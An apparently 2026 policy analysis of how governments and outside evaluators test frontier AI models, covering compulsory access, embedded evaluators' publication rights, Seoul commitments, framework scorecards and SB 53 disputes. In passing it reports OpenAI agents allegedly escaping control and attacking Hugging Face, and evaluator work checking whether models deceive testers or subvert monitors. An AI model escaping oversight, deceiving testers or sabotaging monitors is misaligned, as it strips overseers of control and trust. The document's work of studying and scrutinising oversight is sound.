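Developers have a reasonable commercial argument for sharing unreleased models only with their home government. Each additional government adds officials, computers and laws that a developer has to trust, and a company could hardly keep a model secret after sharing it with twenty governments. However, not every government needs the model. If American testers found that a model's safeguards failed, they could tell the British or South Korean government without sharing the model. The White House's stated concern was about sharing models, so it need not have prevented testers from sharing findings.

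### Proposals for compulsory access

In October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praises the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

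The committee lists the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as another gap. This power is separate from access, since a government could have the right to test every model without the right to delay any of them. The peer who complained about Fable 5 and Mythos wanted the institute to be able to delay models. That is a much bigger step than access, because a mistaken veto could cost a company a great deal and deprive the public of a useful product.

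It is doubtful whether a British law on access would have helped in September. The committee itself notes that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there, so a duty that depended on a British release wouldn't have applied to it. (It might have applied to Fable 5.1, the version for general use.)

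A law could still have helped Anthropic decline the White House's request, since a company can more easily refuse if complying would break another country's law. If the White House had issued an order instead, as the US government did in June, Anthropic would have faced contradictory legal duties and might have withdrawn from the British market. The committee seems aware that domestic law won't be enough, since it also wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety. It is collecting evidence on how Britain could pursue a convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

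In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would continue to test their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would focus on the most consequential risks. Microsoft argues that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for models that may have new capabilities. It also wants legislation letting governments respond in stages, from asking for more information to restricting access to computing power.

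A call for compulsory testing is more striking from Microsoft, a developer and Seoul signatory, than from a committee of MPs. But Microsoft has an interest in the outcome. A rule limited to models at the "true frontier" might burden its competitors more, and the company wants governments to build on emerging industry standards, which it helps to write. It does say that governments should keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions.

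Microsoft's plan deals with jurisdiction better than a British law could, because all governments would act, including that of the country where most of the companies are based. Governments would also make their tests comparable and recognise one another's assessments where the methods were equivalent. Britain might then rely on an American result without needing access to the model, but only if it knew how the Americans had tested it. Currently, the American benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

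The United States would probably need a new law to make clearance compulsory, since the executive order's own terms exclude it as a basis for doing so. Some bills in Congress would require evaluation of certain models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration's attitude may also be changing. On 9 October its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported.

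### The case for keeping access voluntary

The British government has generally defended voluntary cooperation. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it planned to give the institute statutory powers, a junior minister replied that the government believed most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by existing expert regulators (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). In a later Commons debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government praised the institute as one of the few labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

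If that is right, Britain achieved without any legal power what few other governments have managed. A willing company can offer things that a statute might not list, such as an unfinished version of a model, a copy without its filters, or time with the engineer who built them. Testers' needs change every few months, much faster than Parliament can amend a law. A company may also tell more to an institute that can't fine it, because its lawyers would want to review every answer if admissions could lead to penalties.

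But the voluntary system has failed repeatedly. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In 2025, it got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. In 2026, it missed Mythos 5.1, apparently at the request of a foreign government, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to refuse access, and an institute that relies on developers for access has a reason to soften what it publishes. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said such an institute "has no teeth" (The Next Web).

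The argument from candour mainly concerns how much a company shares once it has decided to cooperate, but most of the failures occurred because companies didn't share the model in time. A law could therefore set a minimum and leave anything more to goodwill. It might require developers to notify the government of a new frontier model and provide it for testing, with and without safeguards, some weeks before release. Companies that now share more might retreat to the minimum. That risk seems worth accepting to cover developers who share nothing, provided that the penalties apply only to refusing access, not to what the testers find.

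The case for a compulsory minimum is strongest in the United States, where the government can enforce it against most of the leading developers. A British requirement would be weaker because companies could respond by delaying their British releases, but the British market is large enough that many would probably comply.

Even if developers had to give governments access, the public would learn nothing from it unless governments also had to publish something. For each model, testers could be required to state when they had access, which risks they examined, whether they tested it without safeguards, and whether they agreed with the developer's conclusion. The statement would fit on one page and need not reveal trade secrets or methods of attack.

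## Giving outside evaluators access and the right to publish

Government testers decide how much to tell the public, and sometimes they tell it nothing. Outside evaluators, such as non-profit research groups, often want to publish their findings, but they can publish only what their agreements with developers allow. Illinois will set rules for its compulsory audits from 2028. Otherwise, developers and evaluators mostly negotiate the terms themselves, and readers who don't know those terms can't tell how far to trust a reassuring report.

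Many of the newest agreements are for *embedded* evaluation, in which the evaluator's staff work inside the company and can use some of its internal systems and documents. Leaders of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluation in September 2026. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make it credible.

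### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts consider a threat to independence. The open letter would bar an evaluator that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that does other significant business with the developer it assesses. It would also ban payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator paid a flat fee could still soften its report in the hope of another contract, so the letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unfavorable conclusion.

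Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic is paying Faculty, and said in the same announcement that this is not how it should work, according to the headline of an earlier article that Stan links to. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but readers will still have more reason to doubt a favourable report from Faculty than one from an unpaid evaluator.

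Another of OpenAI's evaluators, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI.

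A developer may also want to approve the individual evaluators. OpenAI can screen Transluce's embedded staff for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a developer could use the same power to keep out a known critic. The evaluating organization should therefore disclose how many people the developer rejected.

### What the evaluator sees, and for how long

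An evaluator with access only to the released model can learn what ordinary users can get from it, but so can many other people. Testing a copy without safeguards shows what a thief or a skilled attacker could get. Neither kind of access reveals much about how the developer decided the model was safe.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, the company gave it an unredacted draft of an internal review by the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. METR could therefore compare the company's argument with what Anthropic's own reviewers thought of it.

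A review based on a single document is much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the August risk report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find a bad inference in it, but they can't tell whether a monitor it describes was switched off.

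Talking to staff is the best way for evaluators to learn what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). In OpenAI's pilot, Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under these terms, employees are unlikely to share information that reflects badly on the company.

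Training records can reveal misbehavior during training that tests of the finished model miss. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI intends to let METR examine its largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR would see saved versions of the model, samples of what it did and the records of the monitors watching it, and would set its own priorities within that run. Finding no problems there would be little evidence that other runs were free of them.

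Time limits weaken a reassuring finding more than an alarming one. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and Apollo has six people there for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Evidence that a model sabotages its monitors would stand even if either group found it in the first week, but if a group finds nothing, readers need to know how long it looked.

Evaluators who review a model after its release can draw on evidence from public use, but their review comes too late to affect the decision to release it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

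### Who controls the report

Nearly every developer will want to see a report before publication, and there are good reasons to allow this, since the developer may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker. In its principles for outside assessors, published in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software companies such time, but an agreement needs a deadline, or a slow fix could delay the report indefinitely.

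If a developer revises a document in response to a review, the evaluator can publish reviews of both versions. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's February risk report, and included an appendix on the differences. Readers could then see what METR thought of the argument before Anthropic improved it.

A right to redact does more harm when its grounds are broad. The open letter would allow only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which includes most of what an embedded evaluator is there to see. Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

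The right to block a report is worse, because it affects even the reports that the developer allows. Suppose a developer commissions five reviews, three of them favourable, and vetoes the other two. Readers see only the favourable reviews and are misled, even if each one is honest. A developer's right to withdraw quietly from an assessment can have a similar effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave companies this option. METR also acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had influenced its process and some of its judgement calls.

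When a developer removes text, the evaluator should be able to mark where it was and say whether it matters. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, one of the evaluators, explained METR's omissions in a few lines without revealing any secrets. Sato listed what METR had taken out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of it had affected the conclusions.

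An evaluator also needs the right to disclose what the developer refused to show it. Otherwise readers may assume the evaluator got all the access it wanted. Transluce will report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". Granting them reveals almost no trade secrets, so a developer that won't is probably worried about how its refusals would look.

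### The dispute over publication in autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their most important findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Both sources said the companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Stan's summary of the report. One added that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

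Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. But Anthropic reserves the right to review and approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may disclose any substantial cuts.

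Neither reply fully matches the September promises. A right to approve a new firm's report is a form of editorial control, even if Anthropic intends it to be temporary. Its statement about established evaluators may fairly describe how it behaved, but it doesn't describe every contract. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and a week after the Reuters story, Jurkovic and colleagues, writing for METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers had started work under older terms and expected future agreements to differ.

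OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with "editorial independence", provided that the cuts leave the conclusions intact and evaluators can object to them publicly.

Stan, citing a contract that Reuters saw, writes that laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That claim is hard to reconcile with the terms that METR, Transluce and Apollo have disclosed, which all give the developer some say over confidential information. Stan's wording is too unclear to show that evaluators normally have this freedom.

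Reuters reported that both companies feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who has spent months with one company's training methods will still know them when working at another. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

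Each measure has a drawback. Employees will be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is listening. A ban on evaluators working at two companies would protect secrets better, but few organisations have the necessary expertise, and an evaluator that has seen two companies can tell when one of them is unusually careless. Applying the ban to individuals and not whole organisations would keep some of that benefit. METR has agreements or plans with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies do not seem to have insisted on the wider ban. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

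### What the companies have agreed since

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. Anthropic wants evaluators to see safety information that it can't publish, and to give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

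OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce said its access was not comparable. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

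Under a further restriction, Apollo's evaluators can publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees, and the right to report a refusal makes it more tolerable. But if an engineer says that a manager overruled a safety concern in a meeting, and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may have no other way to prove it. Readers would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

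Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear counterexample could refute any of these claims, but confirming them requires much broader access, since a model might have misbehaved in a part of its training that Apollo never saw.

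By early December Apollo itself was complaining about this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Still, Apollo could complain publicly while the pilot was under way, which a stricter confidentiality agreement would have prevented.

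Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, though the pilot could become a first step toward meeting the commitment, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

### Two agreements compared

Findings from METR's autumn work at Anthropic have been published, while Transluce was due to start at OpenAI only in early December. The terms in the table come from both evaluators, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) provides some details of METR's access.

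| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and pay | Anthropic chose METR, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate | OpenAI approves the embedded staff; it pays for computing but not for the work |
| Access | Private risk report, scores of unreleased models, training measurements, researchers | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety case documents |
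| Requests for more | Anthropic could decline them | OpenAI decides |
| Time | 12 August to 29 October | Six weeks |
| Developer's control | May redact any non-public information | Sees the report first and may request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Marking of redactions | METR may disclose them and say whether findings depended on them | Transluce may say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
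| Disclosure of refusals | METR disclosed that Anthropic could refuse requests | Transluce will list what OpenAI approved and declined |

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the staff involved judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence alone gave an estimate of about 1.9 times, but other plausible assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

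In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Because METR had seen the private risk report, it could show how close to two the figure was. Anthropic's central estimate in that report was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say the speedup was roughly two.

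The evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but the disagreement still appeared in the first sentence of the summary.

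According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

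This is a better reason for secrecy than most commercial ones, because faster research at every laboratory is part of the danger that METR was assessing. But it doesn't justify permanent secrecy, so a time limit like the one in the open letter would suit this evidence. In the meantime, readers have METR's judgement and little means of testing it. Some won't even learn how uncertain the finding is, because AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without giving the range or saying that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

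Transluce has no findings yet, but its terms already bar it from publishing what it finds about the internal-only model. If that model deceives its testers and the released models don't, the public report will omit the most important result. Transluce is allowed to say that redactions affected its conclusions, but it is less clear whether it could hint at what it found in that model. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly. People with authority over OpenAI will therefore see the result, but nobody outside can tell whether they act on it.

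### What paragraph VIII requires

A Seoul signatory does not have to agree to any of these terms. Paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", so a developer could turn away every evaluator and still comply by explaining that outsiders play no part. OpenAI has far more to explain than such a developer, because it has let in four organisations and drawn weeks of criticism for the conditions of their access.

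If a developer gives outside evaluators access, its explanation should name them and state the terms they worked under. A developer that says METR reviewed a risk report leaves out something important if it could have stopped METR from publishing. Readers of the October review learned about Anthropic's veto from METR, but paragraph VIII puts the duty to explain on the developer.

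## Checking whether a developer has kept its promise

The Seoul signatories did not appoint anyone to check whether they kept their commitments. Watchdog groups, academics and journalists do most of the checking, using what developers publish and what evaluators are free to reveal. California's attorney general can also demand records.

### How an outsider checks

The first step is to collect and date the system cards and their corrections, incident reports, statements to journalists, and every version of the safety framework. Copies are worth saving because companies often withdraw documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep, as Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

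The checker then compares what the developer did with what it promised, and each version of the promise with the one before. xAI's record shows why both comparisons matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. Anyone who had read the framework could see that discrepancy. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final framework, released in August, omitted those thresholds, so someone who read only that version would not have known that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

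The next step is to look for the developer's reasons for any change. The signatories promised to explain changes publicly, so a missing explanation is itself a breach.

Finally, the checker should list what only an insider could confirm. An outsider can establish what changed and when, but seldom why. For example, the order of events at xAI looks bad, but the company may have dropped the thresholds because it thought the tests were poor.

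### Who has published a framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. Nine days later, the non-profit watchdog The Midas Project (2025) reported in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled all components of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

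The tracker's headline figure is stricter than a count of published frameworks. The ten developers that fell short included Meta, which had published a framework just before the deadline, and xAI, which had published only a draft.

Twelve companies had frameworks in METR's December 2025 count. Ten were among the original sixteen, and two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the remaining eight companies. Six had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

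At least two of the six frameworks were still missing in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found no framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and advised Mistral to publish one.

The commitments cover only frontier models, so a signatory without a framework could argue that it has stopped building them and has nothing to report. This is the only respectable defence, and it would be less convincing from a company that advertises its models as rivals to the best.

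### What the twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it gives little detail and 75% if it gives substantial detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute a particular one.

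Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, though the study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

These scores are less bad than they sound, because the benchmark is an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. A better comparison is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. Most of the twelve could therefore double their scores by adopting provisions that already exist.

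For someone checking promises, vague thresholds matter more than total scores. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI was an exception. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. People could argue about what counts as a generation, but an auditor with the company's records could at least try to apply the test.

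Only OpenAI and G42 described any process for outsiders to verify their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional. All twelve developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so anyone who had read the frameworks could have expected the dispute over vetoes in autumn 2026.

### How frameworks have changed since

Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so their scores don't cover version 3.0, which followed in February 2026, or the four later versions that METR lists.

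As American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated more complete frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use. But four of the five companies also weakened or dropped their promises to pause if risks appeared, which the institute's reviewers criticized.

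Some of the companies explained that their willingness to pause depends on what competitors do. This condition had some precedent. In version 2.2, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, and OpenAI had a similar clause.

The reason is serious, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Publishing it satisfies the Seoul promise to explain changes. But the reason is hard to reconcile with the promise in paragraph IV to stop in the extreme case, which has no exception for what competitors are doing.

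Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for other changes. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a change log and stated reasons.

### The wider scorecards

Wang and colleagues also graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

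The average score was about 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, on the strength of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored nothing and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right. If eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three criteria, the average is at most 21%.)

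The AI Safety Index is more recent and depends more on opinion. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades. Since the previous edition in December 2025, OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C and Meta has risen from D to D+. Eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than overall, and Meta got the same grade for both. The reviewers, then, generally considered companies better at describing their safety work than at doing it.

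| Developer | Framework study, December 2025 | Safety Index, overall, July 2026 | Safety Index, information sharing | White House study, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | B- | 83% |
| Google | 20% | C | B- | 77% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | 67% |
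| xAI | 16% | F | D | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | No framework | F | D- | Not a signatory |
| IBM | No framework | Not graded | Not graded | 53% |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the method of the White House study, scores developers on 100 indicators, from the data they train on to the effects of their models on society. The average rose from 37 points in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of that fall occurred because the index's researchers revised the indicators and added secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The averages are therefore not directly comparable.

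### What the scores cannot show

All of these exercises rely mainly on what companies publish or tell the graders, who can seldom check whether it is true. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for millions of contractor chats when any scorecard would have given the company credit for having them. Scores can also be too low. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero in the White House study. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework gets credit for having a threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch anything dangerous.

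The graders also choose which items to score, and their choice affects the ranking. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework. AI Lab Watch, which also counts other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither ranking is wrong, but they give different impressions of Meta.

Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This objection has some merit for indicators about safeguards that a company runs itself, but it doesn't apply to the missing framework, which a developer of open models can write as easily as anyone else. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns. The four companies that ignored the institute's survey took the bottom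 four places. They may be the least careful, or the reviewers may just have had less information about them.

The most serious weakness is that a company can raise its score without revealing anything that matters. All sixteen companies in the White House study got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they had joined a government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but several don't make models that produce either. IBM scored highest in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, with 95 points, but has never published the framework it promised at Seoul.

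A company could also improve its framework score by changing "may" to "will" throughout. California's law discourages this, because a large developer that breaks a firm promise in its framework risks a fine.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project made the first public accusation in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at this rating against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed the model could not do.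 The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card.

An outsider can judge part of this dispute by reading the framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read it and found no ambiguity. The rest of the dispute depends on what the model can do, and OpenAI admits it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and expert judgement.

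OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending its framework, which SB 53 allows if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Instead, it explained how it read the rule in the system card of the first model the rule might have applied to. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always read the rule that way or changed its reading to fit the model.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times during the year. The complaint this time concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s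 AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and weapons, because OpenAI assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, which the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess. SB 53 also requires a developer to summarise the assessments its framework calls for, so assigning tiers to a model in private would not be enough.

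California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly brought a case on either accusation. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its later actions concern the attack on Hugging Face. The office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office (2026), *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Around the same time, Bonta said the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*).

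California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

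The suit is partly about disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. No court has yet tested these claims. But a scorecard would have counted OpenAI's assurances as good disclosure, and their truth came into question only because of an attack on another company. The attorney general can now use legal powers to get the internal records that would show whether the assurances were true.

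In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In Congress, three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a regulator could check a developer's claims before a model is released instead of after an accident.

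### Grading one developer

OpenAI is useful to grade because it does well on the scorecards and also faces the most specific accusations. The table applies the eleven questions from the Seoul text to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. "Partly" means OpenAI has published some of the answer.

| Question | Mark | Document | What an outsider cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risks assessed, and when | Partly | Astra system card, which has no section on loss of control as a risk category | Whether OpenAI made that assessment privately |
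| 2. Thresholds, and how close Astra came | Partly | Preparedness Framework; the card rates Astra "critical" for cyber | Astra's tiers under the newer framework |
| 3. Safeguards, and what happens if they fail | Partly | Preparedness Framework, which lists "potential safeguards" | Whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for a "critical" model |
| 4. Who is responsible | Answered | Preparedness Framework: an advisory group, senior management and a board committee | How often managers overrule the advisers |
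| 5. Which outsiders took part | Partly | *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators | Whether any outsider judged the framework itself |
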